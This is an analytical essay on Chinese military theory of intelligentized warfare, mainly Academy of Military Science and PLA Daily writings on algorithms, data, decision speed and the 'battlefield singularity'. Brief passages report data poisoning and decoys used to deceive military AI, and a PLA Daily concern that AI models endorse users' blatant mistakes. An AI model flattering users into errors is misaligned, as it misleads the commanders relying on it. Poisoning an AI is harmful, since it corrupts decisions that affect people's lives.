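# Core claims of the PLA's theory of intelligentized warfare in Academy of Military Science writings

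## The Academy, its journal and the idea of intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is Chinese military theorists' term for a form of war they expect artificial intelligence to bring about. In their account, it follows mechanized warfare, fought with tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatized warfare, in which the outcome depends on gathering, sharing and denying information through networks. Theorists commonly hold that algorithms, data and computing power will become decisive military resources and that the side that decides faster will win. Some add that combat may become too fast for human thought, and that commanders and machines will have to decide together. The idea spread through the publications of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, in the late 2010s and appeared in a government white paper in 2019.

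The Academy of Military Science (AMS) in Beijing is the PLA's central research institution for military theory. It is separate from the PLA's National Defense University, which also publishes theory. The Japanese defence researcher Iida calls the Academy the PLA's think-tank in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. The Academy produces books, including the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, and the journal *China Military Science* (*Zhongguo Junshi Kexue*). In *The Chinese Way of War*, a study for the US Army from the research corporation MITRE, Thomas (2020) likens the journal to the American professional military journals *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*. AMS researchers also write short theory articles for *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. AMS experts help compile the *Junyu*, the PLA's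 official glossary of military terms.

Of these, only the glossary is issued to the whole force to follow. The rest is theory, and official doctrine is made through a separate process. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) describes how the PLA identifies the prevailing "form of warfare" and a primary strategic direction, then designs its military strategic guidelines around them. The PLA and the Party leadership themselves define the main attributes of the form of warfare. In the guidelines current when the paper was written, the form was informatized warfare and the direction was the sea to the east and southeast, towards Taiwan and the South China Sea. An AMS author can argue that the form is changing, and may persuade the leadership, but the argument has no official standing until the leadership adopts it.

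### The three forms of war

The sequence starts from a scheme in the Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, which, in Iida's summary, gives war three essential elements: matter, energy and information. Mechanized warfare uses matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. As information and communications technology spreads, information becomes critical to victory and war becomes informatized. Good information makes joint operations efficient, while cyberattacks and other non-physical means can paralyse an enemy's chain of command. The book presented informatized warfare as the war of the future. Two years later, the 2015 defence white paper said that war was evolving faster towards informatization and made "informatized local wars" the basis of military preparation. Iida treats such discussions as background to the white paper, which is reasonable, though the order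 of publication alone can't show that the Academy's book caused the change.

The definition of this next form of warfare came from outside the AMS. Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming and Chen Fenyou, of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, wrote in *PLA Daily* in July 2018 that intelligentized warfare is a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". In 2019, Li Minghai, of the same university's National Security College, defined it more fully as integrated warfare that rests on an Internet of Things (a network of connected devices) and uses intelligentized weapons and a matching strategy on land, at sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain includes the minds of national leaders and commanders.

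Neither definition sets a threshold for when AI counts as an army's primary support. If an army uses AI to sort drone footage but human officers choose every target, two theorists can disagree about whether the new form of warfare has arrived.

The argument that intelligentized warfare must arrive is historical, with a Marxist premise. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an October 2026 article in 解放军报 (*PLA Daily*) on trends in military intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to use, it forces changes in the way of fighting almost at once, often against the commanders' will. Li Shijiang and his co-authors cite gunpowder, which made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, and the steam engine, which led to mechanized warfare. Each advance changed weapons first, then formations, methods of operation and theory, and finally the form of war. They expect intelligent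 technology to do the same.

Li Minghai argues from economics that people fight the way they produce, so the agrarian era had spears and swords, the industrial era had tanks and aircraft, and the information age has informatized warfare. Once AI takes over calculation from the human brain and becomes the dominant method of production, a fourth mode of war follows.

The argument is a sound enough reason to expect AI to matter in war, but it is weak proof of inevitability. The list contains only technologies that did transform war, so it can't show that every important technology will. The argument also gives no dates, and it assumes the point that most needs support, that AI belongs with gunpowder and steam rather than with the many inventions that improved an existing way of fighting.

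In a November 2026 *PLA Daily* article on 中国军网, *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* (on learning war from war in the intelligent age), Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei distinguish the stages of warfare by the kind of speed that wins. They argue that mechanized armies competed mostly in the speed of movement and of weapons, and informatized armies in how fast the whole combat system ran. They predict that intelligentized armies will compete in how fast that system improves itself during the war. Unlike the 2018 and 2019 definitions, this prediction gives observers something to look for.

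### A break, or the highest stage of informatized war

Theorists disagree about how new intelligentized warfare is. The two National Defense University texts above emphasize a break with earlier warfare. Li Minghai writes of disruptive change, and Li Shijiang's group writes of another major military revolution.

Wang Li, of a research academy under the state-owned defence electronics company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, took the other side in 2017. Wang argued that military intelligentization inherits and develops informatization and will change informatized warfare gradually. In practice, Wang says, intelligent control gets the most out of mechanized and informatized weapons. Wang still wants China to pursue "disruptive technologies", arguing that the first power to achieve a breakthrough will dictate the rules of war.

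In *PLA Daily* in March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA Army Infantry College made the best-known case for continuity between informatized and intelligentized warfare. They note that intelligentized warfare was once a subcategory of informatized warfare, alongside "digital" and "networked" warfare. Digital warfare centred on individual circuits and networked warfare on network systems, while intelligentized warfare centres on intelligence that humans and machines exercise together. They call it the highest form of informatized warfare and claim both continuity and novelty by saying it has "sublated" its predecessor, a term from Hegel and Marx that means superseding something while preserving what was in it.

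Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, takes a middle position. Li argues that because AI is a kind of information technology, intelligentized warfare is bound to be informatized warfare at a higher level. But AI might still change war as much as mechanization or nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. Iida considers this position the broadest common ground in the debate.

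The Academy's 2013 scheme favours continuity, although it does not address this question directly. If a war's form depends on whether matter, energy or information decides it, AI does not create a new form, because it processes information rather than adding a fourth element. Li Minghai sees a break because he classifies wars by methods of production. By that standard, a machine that replaces the brain in calculation does look like the start of a new era. Much of the disagreement is therefore about classification, though evidence could settle Li Dapeng's question of how far AI will change combat.

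The AMS has a smaller part in this dispute than its reputation suggests. Neither of the texts Iida cites for a break comes from the AMS. In September 2019, the AMS researcher Yuan Yi (printed as "Yuan Yun" in Iida) published an article in *PLA Daily* with Guo Yonghong and Bai Guangwei on how to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Iida lists it among the articles that treat the three as complementary.

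### Who speaks for the Academy

Different institutions produced different editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, and writers sometimes misattribute them. The AMS wrote the 2013 edition and published it through its own Military Science Press. The 2020 edition is a National Defense University book, as Mayer (2025) correctly states in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, though some writers also credit it to the AMS. Puranen and Kukkola make the opposite mistake, citing a 2013 edition but describing the work as a National Defence University textbook. Misattribution matters most for the 2020 edition because Mayer and others use it as the main evidence that intelligentized warfare has entered Chinese doctrine.

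Articles in the journal require the same care, because their authors come from across the PLA. In 2017 it published a long article by Luo Derong, a senior colonel at the PLA Nanjing Political Science Academy, explaining the military strategic guidelines. In 2016 it published an article by a doctoral supervisor and a student at a medical university, who predicted that war would evolve into "biological control warfare". The journal has also published work under the Academy's name, including a 2005 study of "war control" by an AMS research group, and a 2012 interview with Major General Chen Zhou, then director of the AMS Center for National Defense Policy.

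A claim is the Academy's only if its author worked there or the Academy put its name to the text. An outsider's article in *China Military Science* shows only that the editors thought the argument worth printing. An article in *PLA Daily* is even weaker evidence of the Academy's views. In a January 2019 issue cited by Thomas, for example, Li Minghai of the National Defense University predicted that war would turn from a clash of systems into an algorithm contest. Affiliations need checking even when the name is familiar. Iida identifies Yuan Yi as an AMS researcher in connection with an April 2019 article, but the November 2026 article under that name lists no affiliation for any of its three authors.

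### How much AI the journal carried

Thomas sorted more than 400 titles from roughly twenty years of *China Military Science* by subject. The count shows that from 2013 to 2018, the first years of Xi Jinping's leadership, the journal focused on subjects other than intelligentized warfare.

| Subject | Items, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|
| Civil-military integration | 32 |
| Information operations and information warfare | 23 |
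| Cyber issues | 11 |
| Marx | 7 |
| Big data | 4 |
| Cloud operations | 3 |
| The game of Go | 3 |
| Unmanned aerial vehicles | 3 |
| Algorithm war | 1 |
| AI to dispel the fog of war | 1 |
| AI and the law of armed conflict | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 |

In six years of a journal with six issues a year, only four items name AI, algorithms or autonomous weapons outright. A fifth, on the challenges of a "new intelligence era", may also count. Over the same period Thomas lists 19 titles on Mao Zedong's thought. Even the Go items are doubtful evidence of interest in AI. Thomas gives the title of only one, Zhou Xiaoyu's "Strategic Thinking in the Game of Go". It appeared in the last issue of 2015, before the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and Chinese military theorists held a workshop on the match. The passage Thomas quotes from it is about making small moves to draw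 out an opponent's intentions.

Thomas worked mostly from titles in the journal's English table of contents, so the count would leave out an article that discussed AI under a general heading. Very few translations of the 2018 articles existed, and Thomas had no issues for 2019 and 2020, just when the subject was growing. For the later period Thomas relied on *PLA Daily*, and the study's conclusion that intelligentization "appears to be taking center stage" is based largely on newspaper articles, many by authors outside the AMS. The survey therefore supports only the claim that AI was a minor subject in the titles of the Academy's journal up to 2018.

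### Official status

The 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, gave the theory its first official recognition. It states that war is already evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon".

Thomas distrusts the document and calls its picture of a PLA still struggling to complete mechanization a fabrication, in the old tradition of appearing weak when strong. But Thomas mainly cites Chinese articles and reports on AI and quantum technology, and articles about future weapons are poor evidence of what the PLA already has.

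Since then the official language has moved mostly toward the continuity camp. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In March 2026 a military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, named intelligentization among the priorities of defence spending for the first time, according to the *Global Times* report *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点* (郭, 2026). Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, told 郭 that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress in informatization, while intelligentization had only just begun. This is close to what Ren and Jing wrote in 2018 about fusing the three. It doesn't refute the theorists of a break, who could support the same budget and still expect a revolution later.

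Xi addressed the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the network information system, to gradually establish an "intelligent military system". The Chinese report, 新华社's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), uses *zhinenghua* for "intelligent" in that last phrase, the same word as in intelligentized warfare. But Xi was setting a goal for building the armed forces, and neither report says he declared that the form of war has changed. The lecturer at the session came from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, not from the AMS.

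An official definition of intelligentized warfare would most naturally appear in the new edition of the *Junyu*, the PLA's glossary of military terms. 康 and 贾 (2026), in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, reported in *PLA Daily* on 29 November 2026 that the glossary was being issued to the whole force and that more than 80 per cent of its content had been updated since the 2011 edition. New entries include "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology". The article doesn't define intelligentized warfare or mention whether the glossary does. It quotes an AMS expert who worked on the glossary and described it as meeting the basic needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions".

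## Algorithms, data and computing as combat power

Whatever theorists call the coming form of war, they have to explain how AI would win it. In CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey from an American research organization, Chinese writers put the weight on data, algorithms and computing power. Pieced together from several authors, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every form of war has a dominant resource, and superiority in it brings victory.
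2. AI turns data into targets, plans and actions, so the means of processing data become the dominant resource.
3. Where two sides have comparable weapons and networks, the side with the better algorithm therefore wins.

The argument starts with Li Minghai's link between production and war. In Iida's summary, information superiority is one of the main conditions of victory in the information age, and superiority in calculation replaces it in the age of AI. The Academy's 2013 scheme of matter, energy and information only partly supports this, because data and algorithms are both information and the scheme provides no basis for ranking one above the other.

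The first step also simplifies the history. *军规先于算法* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article whose title means "military rules come before algorithms", argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons never changed war by technology alone. Armies had to build organization, tactics and command around them. Even when a resource dominates an era, it may not decide which side wins if both armies have it.

### Data and computing power

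Chinese writers call data the foundation of intelligentized warfare and the "new oil". Raw sensor readings, like crude oil, are worth little until someone refines them. But data is less interchangeable than oil, because recordings of one destroyer's radar may reveal little about another class of ship. Recordings also go out of date when the enemy changes equipment, and the enemy can forge them.

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has little recent combat data of its own. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Their authors worry about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, and about its high-end sensors. PLA-affiliated authors wrote only 20 of the articles, and even they may not know about the latest military programmes. Bresnick also counted recommendations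 as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The study is therefore better evidence of Chinese experts' concerns than of the data the PLA holds.

One Chinese reply is that armies can gather much of the useful data in peacetime. Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao propose a way to do this in *科学认识智能化网电空间作战* (2020), a *PLA Daily* article on cyber and electronic warfare. Armies would record radio, television and satellite signals over an area until software can model their normal pattern. A disturbance in that pattern could then reveal a stealthy intruder that emits no signals. This might work for detection, but the recordings can't show how an enemy commander reacts under fire.

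Simulated battles could fill that gap, though Chinese specialists dispute that they can forecast a war. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang (2020), in *更加逼真地预演战争*, observe that the forecasts are often far off, sometimes because the data, scenario or model doesn't match reality, and sometimes because war is random in ways no correction can remove. They would use simulations to explore a problem rather than predict its outcome. An algorithm that learns from simulated battles inherits the same faults.

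Computing power matters because data loses value with time. If a missile launcher moves every ten minutes, a computer that takes an hour to find it in satellite images will give a location the launcher has already left. This is why the writers in CNA's survey regard processing large amounts of data in real time as essential.

Computing is also where China depends most visibly on foreign technology. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have sought advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a study from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, 翟文中 and 謝沛學 (2024) conclude that foreign technology restrictions and other factors will keep China behind the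 United States in military AI in the short term. But they think the PLA can compensate by concentrating on certain kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment in new tactics.

The official Chinese answer is self-reliance. *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhang Zhan, political commissar of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, called in 2026 for breakthroughs that would "fundamentally reverse dependence on others". In setting this goal, he concedes that China still depends on others. A stronger reply would be that a chip shortage would hold back some military uses much more than others. Training a large model takes a great many advanced chips, while running a small target-recognition program on a drone takes far less computing power.

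### War with "data in the loop"

*打造未来作战优势链路* (Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, 2020), published in *PLA Daily* on 11 February 2020, gives a detailed version of the second step, from data to action. The newspaper lists no institution for either author, so the article can't count as an AMS text.

Li and Zhao describe informatized operations as war with "people in the loop", which depends mainly on human intelligence and the processing capacity of information systems. They describe intelligentized operations as war with "data in the loop", which depends on flows of data and energy, and in which the two sides compete first for control of data. They use "in the loop" to distinguish whether human or machine processing limits performance, whereas in Western debates about autonomous weapons the phrase usually refers to a person who must approve an attack. Li and Zhao still describe their decision algorithms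 as aids, and on the same newspaper page Zhao Guolin's group even expects AI to multiply the benefits of having people in the loop.

In the chain that Li and Zhao propose, satellites, drones and underwater detectors supply data from every domain, and machines take over most of the cleaning, searching and pattern recognition from human analysts. Computing power then combines the data, so that an image and a radio signal from the same ship, for example, can form one record. Algorithms, which improve through training, use these records to plan the battle. The chain ends with weapons, which receive routes and strike plans in advance or in real time and correct their aim as targets move.

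Li and Zhao's argument is weakest on planning. They want algorithms to find connections between apparently unrelated things that nobody could deduce. But a program that searches enough data will also find coincidences, and planners will struggle to tell these from real connections because they have few real battles to check them against.

Parts of the chain already exist. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the Chinese arms company Norinco, in use during a PLA exercise. The system dispatched drones and used their data to model the battlefield, track targets, plan strikes, distribute firing information and carry out follow-up strikes. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA procurement requests by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found demand for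 data-fusion algorithms and for software that supports targeting decisions. The PLA plainly wants this chain and can make parts of it work in training, but an enemy who jams the drones and sets out decoys would be a much harder test.

The same sequence appears in a 2026 article in the Academy's journal, *China Military Science*. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, which is not an AMS body, wrote that the PLA must collect and analyse huge amounts of battlefield data to display the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce optimal plans, and AI should automate decisions in real time. InternetUA also describes a second article in the journal, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology who want algorithms and big data to help commanders process information and develop plans.

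Both articles are by writers outside the Academy, so neither commits it to the argument. Zhu's article describes automating decisions, while the other describes helping commanders make them. It would be unwise to rely on this difference, because Zhu's wording has been translated through English and Ukrainian.

Even in the original, "optimal" depends on assumptions. A planning algorithm can rank plans only after someone specifies how many ships it is worth losing to avoid a day's delay and how the enemy is likely to respond. The best plan under those assumptions may be a poor one if the enemy responds differently.

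### The algorithm contest

Li Minghai goes furthest, predicting in 2019 an "algorithm contest" (*suanfa boyi*) in which superiority in algorithms determines superiority in war. *Boyi* is also the Chinese word for a game in game theory. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, translate the phrase as "algorithm game", while The Washington Times (2019) uses "algorithms competition".

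Li argues that the side with superior algorithms can forecast the battlefield quickly and accurately, and so devise the best way to fight and even win before fighting. "Digital staff officers" would automate some decisions. The general idea is still current. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) describes AI as transforming the "mechanisms of victory", a term Li also used.

Game theory gives a reason to doubt the forecast, because each player's best move depends on what the other does. A commander who knows that an enemy computer is forecasting the next move can act unpredictably or in ways that mislead the forecast. Li's account works best against an opponent who has no comparable algorithm, so it fits a contest between algorithms poorly.

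AMS researchers have made narrower claims than Li's about war as a whole. Iida reports that in April 2019 Yuan Yi and two co-authors at the Academy argued that AI reacts far faster than people in tactical command, including air, missile and network defence. Lei Xiayunbin, Wu Yuqing and Wang Hui write in *多模态大模型在军事智能中的研究与启示* (2026) that large models which combine several kinds of data are gradually changing how armed forces process information. Two of the three give their affiliation as "Military Science, Beijing", which is probably the AMS.

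The Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for "war control", the ability to regulate the intensity and scope of fighting precisely enough to achieve the state's aims. Escalation must not, for instance, threaten the state's survival or do fundamental damage to its economy. War control requires a commander to foresee the enemy's reactions. Wang and Dotson suggest that Li's algorithms might make such foresight seem possible, though the Academy does not make this connection itself. They add that, as far as they knew in 2019, the PLA had not adopted ideas like Li's in its formal doctrine.

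### What "decisive" means

Chinese writers who call real-time computing essential are making the plausible claim that victory requires it, as it requires fuel. Li's hope of winning before fighting comes close to the much stronger claim that superior algorithms are enough to win.

The clearest argument that a better algorithm is not enough for greater combat power is that an army also needs ammunition. Suppose one army has 100 missiles and an algorithm that lets 80 per cent of them hit worthwhile targets. Its enemy has 200 missiles and a worse algorithm that lets 50 per cent do so. The enemy hits 100 targets and the first army hits 80.

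Chinese authors largely accept the point. Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng write that the advantages of their chain must ultimately show in the weapons and platforms that carry out the operation. Li Jiyong (2020), in *把脉未来新型步兵特质*, argues that future infantry must be able to fire bullets as well as missiles, because long-range and unmanned attack won't eliminate close combat. Zhang Junshe, the military commentator whom 郭 interviewed, wants the PLA to keep mechanization as its foundation and informatization as its guide while it moves towards intelligentization.

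The claim that algorithms decide wars is most defensible when it is limited to armies with similar weapons and networks, where the better algorithm makes the difference. This limited claim is less useful to the PLA than it looks, because it doesn't imply that better algorithms can lift a weaker army past a stronger one. Part of AI's appeal in China is the hope of doing exactly that. Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

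Wang Ronghui, of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, rejects the ranking altogether. In Iida's summary, Wang argues that people remain the decisive factor because big data, deep learning and smart chips are all products of human wisdom. The argument is weak as it stands, because people also invented the tank, and that doesn't show whether tanks or their crews decide a battle.

### Equal algorithms, unequal data

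If both sides use the same targeting program but only one has years of recordings of the other's ships and radars, that side will find more targets. AI still turns data into targets, as the argument requires, but the difference in results comes from the data because both sides have the same algorithm. If this war has a dominant resource, it is data. Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, who put control of data first, explain this case better than Li Minghai does.

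The case is realistic because algorithms spread. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used leading American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. An army can learn from the outputs of a rival's model more easily than it can obtain the rival's archive of sonar recordings. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington think that American and Chinese efforts may end in parity. In that case, they would look for an edge in how each force uses its networks, especially in how far commanders delegate decisions.

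### A better algorithm, false data

The side with the better program can still end up with the wrong targets and plans if the enemy corrupts the program's data. The enemy might slip misleading examples into the training data, so that the program learns to class a missile launcher as a lorry, or might set out decoys during the battle. The program's speed may make matters worse, since missiles can be on their way to the decoys before anyone notices.

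Chinese authors have raised this objection themselves. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020), in *管控好智能化风险*, note that breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when the data is "poisonous". *淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, a paper on PLA wargaming published by Taiwan's navy, recommends using data poisoning and tactical deception against the PLA's AI. The American research organization RAND also warns, in a review of PLA writing, that closer integration of AI might create weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

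Errors can also come from a commander's own side. According to the South China Morning Post, a *PLA Daily* article calls AI models' tendency to endorse a user's blatant mistakes a "severe threat" to a military that increasingly relies on automated systems.

Some of the Chinese proposals would help guard against false data. Li and Zhao want to combine different kinds of sensors, and a decoy that fools a camera may not fool a radar. Zhao Guolin's group proposes software that automatically checks incoming data. Li Minghai expects a "cloud brain", a network linking dispersed units, to reconfigure itself quickly after a cyberattack and keep its ability to decide. This addresses the loss of a network but not the corruption of its data, and a network that recovers quickly can also spread false data quickly. In December 2026, *PLA Daily* proposed a human safeguard in *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, which credits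 algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition but relies on people to understand complex situations.

The PLA can test the theory that the better algorithm wins only if it measures an algorithm's quality, including its resistance to deception, before the battle. The experts in Bresnick's study doubt that the PLA's standards and its testing and evaluation are robust enough. Without a prior measure, a defender of the theory could reply that an algorithm misled by false data was never the better one. "Better" would then just mean whichever algorithm won, and the theory would predict nothing.

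## Decision speed and the battlefield singularity

An army can measure how quickly it makes decisions, even though it may not know before a battle whether it has the better algorithm. Chinese writers on decision speed often start from the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American colonel John Boyd. In this model, each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do and acts. It then starts again, because the fighting has changed the situation.

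The side that completes the loop first can act while the other is responding to conditions that no longer exist. Suppose a tank column needs 15 minutes to cross a bridge. An artillery commander who completes the loop in 10 minutes hits the column on the bridge, while one who needs 20 minutes hits an empty bridge and has to find the tanks again.

The case for AI rests on the limits of the human brain. Dong Jianmin, whose affiliation Iida doesn't give, wrote in *China National Defense Daily* in February 2019 that human senses can't take in large volumes of constantly changing information, so decisions that depend on the commander alone come too late to be of much use. Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian likewise argue in *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入* that unaided human decisions can hardly keep up with modern war. In the Taiwanese naval paper on PLA wargaming, 張志威 warns that two PLA decision systems,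 "War Skull" and "Prophet", could enable the PLA to make decisions faster than Taiwan's navy.

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu give figures for the trend in a 2021 PLA Daily article, which lists no institution for them.

| War | Length of the OODA loop |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
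| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost real time |

The authors cite no source, and the later figures look like the time from finding a target to hitting it, not the time a general needs to plan a campaign. By their figures, the loop shrank more than 400-fold between 1991 and 2003, before modern machine learning, so armies can speed up a great deal without AI making the decisions. The authors attribute the 2020 figure to drones that both find and strike targets. Such drones save time mainly because nobody has to pass the target to another unit.

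### The AlphaGo workshop

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016), a Chinese commentary from just after the match, the result persuaded more people that an age of intelligent technology had begun. The PLA held seminars and workshops on the match. *China Military Science* published a summary of the views expressed at one workshop about the match and the use of AI in command decisions.

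In *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Kania (2017) cites this summary to support the claims that AI would be critical to military power in intelligentized warfare and that the PLA feared a "generational gap" would open between its capabilities and those of the United States. Kania doesn't name the speakers or say whether they discussed the limits of comparing Go with war. The editors were summarizing other people's views, so the summary doesn't establish either claim as the Academy's position.

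According to Kania, PLA strategists drew a bolder conclusion about command. They thought AlphaGo had shown that AI could do the kind of complex analysis and strategy that war requires, and might do it better than the human mind. One commentary compared the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. In a shorter essay, *China’s Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), Kania supports this account with Yuan Yi's January 2017 article "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?". Iida places Yuan at the AMS in 2019, which makes this the closest link between the Academy and the strategists' reading of AlphaGo.

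The comparison with Go has serious limits. Go has fixed rules, and both players see every stone. Li Shihua's group writes that commanders in intelligentized war face incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries to the fighting and unclear rules of engagement. Yin Qiyue, Zhao Meijing, Ni Wancheng and colleagues point out in *兵棋推演的智能决策技术与挑战* (2023) that even wargames differ from Go, because the sides are unequal, chance plays a part and decisions carry high risks.

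Go players also take turns, so AlphaGo couldn't move twice while Lee was thinking, however fast it calculated. It won by choosing better moves. The match is therefore evidence that AI can make good decisions in a game, but it provides little evidence about the value of completing the OODA loop first. Real-time strategy games are a better test of speed because both sides act at once. The Taiwanese study *從下棋到作戰* (謝沛學, 2021) describes how researchers moved from Go to these games and then to computer wargames, where AI has to perform well before it can contribute to military decisions.

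Some Chinese writers take the analogy further. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. One argument in these articles is that AI could predict future wars without learning from human experience of war, just as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself without studying human games. But AlphaZero could learn this way because its practice games followed exactly the same rules as real ones, whereas a simulated war follows rules that its designers have guessed.

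### Where the "singularity" comes from

Kania's report made the phrase "battlefield singularity" known in English and credited the idea to "certain PLA thinkers". The supporting note cites one article, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, which is not part of the AMS. Chen published it on the PLA's news site on 18 March 2016, three days after the AlphaGo match ended.

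Scharre translates the central passage in *Hyperwar*, an extract from the book *Four Battlegrounds*. Chen predicts that advances in AI and in joining humans with machines will make combat faster and faster until it reaches a "singularity", when the brain can no longer handle the changing situation and has to give up "most of the decision-making power" to highly intelligent machines. Kania describes a future in which commanders keep ultimate authority but are not involved in each combat decision. A similar idea exists outside China. Scharre compares the singularity with "hyperwar", a term from the retired American general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain.

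Neither Kania nor Scharre attributes the term to an AMS author. The closest AMS argument is in the April 2019 article on tactical command, where Yuan Yi and two colleagues warned of failures when people react too slowly. In Iida's account, they don't speak of a singularity. The evidence therefore links the Academy to Chen's premise about human speed, but not to the prediction that people will lose control of most decisions.

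The technological singularity concerns machines that surpass human intelligence in general, whereas a battlefield singularity requires only that machines act too fast for people to follow. A missile-defence computer that can only track and shoot down missiles could be that fast. Superhuman intelligence would not be enough if the machine took an hour to answer. Takagi also found the technological singularity discussed in *PLA Daily*, in an argument that AI can approach but not surpass human intelligence until that singularity arrives. This view is compatible with Chen's prediction, because a battlefield singularity does not require AI to surpass human intelligence in general.

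### A worked example

The times below are illustrative and don't come from any real system. In the first case, people do everything. In the second, AI observes and analyses, and a person decides. In the third, AI also makes the decision, in a negligible fraction of a second.

| Step | People only | AI observes and analyses | AI also decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | 60 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Analysis | 60 s | 1 s | 1 s |
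| Decision | 120 s | 120 s | about 0 s |
| Action | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 260 s | 142 s | 22 s |

Automating the first two steps saves 118 seconds, but the human decision still takes 120, so its share of the loop rises from 46 to 85 per cent. Chen is at least right that a commander who wants to go much faster now has to shorten or remove the human decision.

The value of the extra speed depends on how fast the situation changes. If a missile will hit a ship in 90 seconds, a defence that takes 142 seconds is useless, but one that takes 22 seconds may save the ship. If an enemy convoy is two days' sail away, all three loops are fast enough. The example therefore supports Yuan's group, who wrote about air, missile and network defence, better than it supports Chen, who wrote about the battlefield in general. Kania notes that air defence and ship-based missile defence are already highly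 automated.

A commander can also stay in the loop and decide faster. If software presented a few worked-out options and the commander chose one in 30 seconds, the total would fall to 52 seconds, which would still be quick enough for the missile.

The contest in speed can't go on indefinitely either. In the fully automated loop, action takes 20 of the 22 seconds, so doubling the speed of the algorithms saves one second, while doubling the speed of the weapon saves ten. Once both sides have automated the decision, the better investment is usually a faster missile or one stationed closer to the target. Network defence is an exception because the action may take only a fraction of a second, so faster algorithms still help.

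### What speed can't find

These figures hold only if the target is real and the sensors can see it. On the same newspaper page as Li Shihua's article, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao describe how Yugoslav forces hid their equipment in the mountains and forests of Kosovo in 1999. By their account, the army kept more than 80 per cent of its combat strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. Li's group puts the OODA loop in that war at about three hours, 24 times as fast as in the Gulf War. The faster loop did little against equipment that NATO couldn't find. Despite hiding its equipment, Yugoslavia didn't win the war and had to withdraw from Kosovo.

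Lu and Liu also suggest that a force can escape a faster enemy by concentrating, striking and scattering before the enemy completes one loop. This depends on how fast the troops move as well as how fast their commander thinks.

A defender of speed can reply that the faster side can use the time it saves to check its target. The side with the 22-second loop could wait another minute for a second look and still act after 82 seconds, well ahead of an enemy who needs 142. This is a good reply if the second look comes from a different kind of sensor, since the same one would probably repeat its mistake. The commander must also be willing to wait, and fear of a faster enemy discourages waiting.

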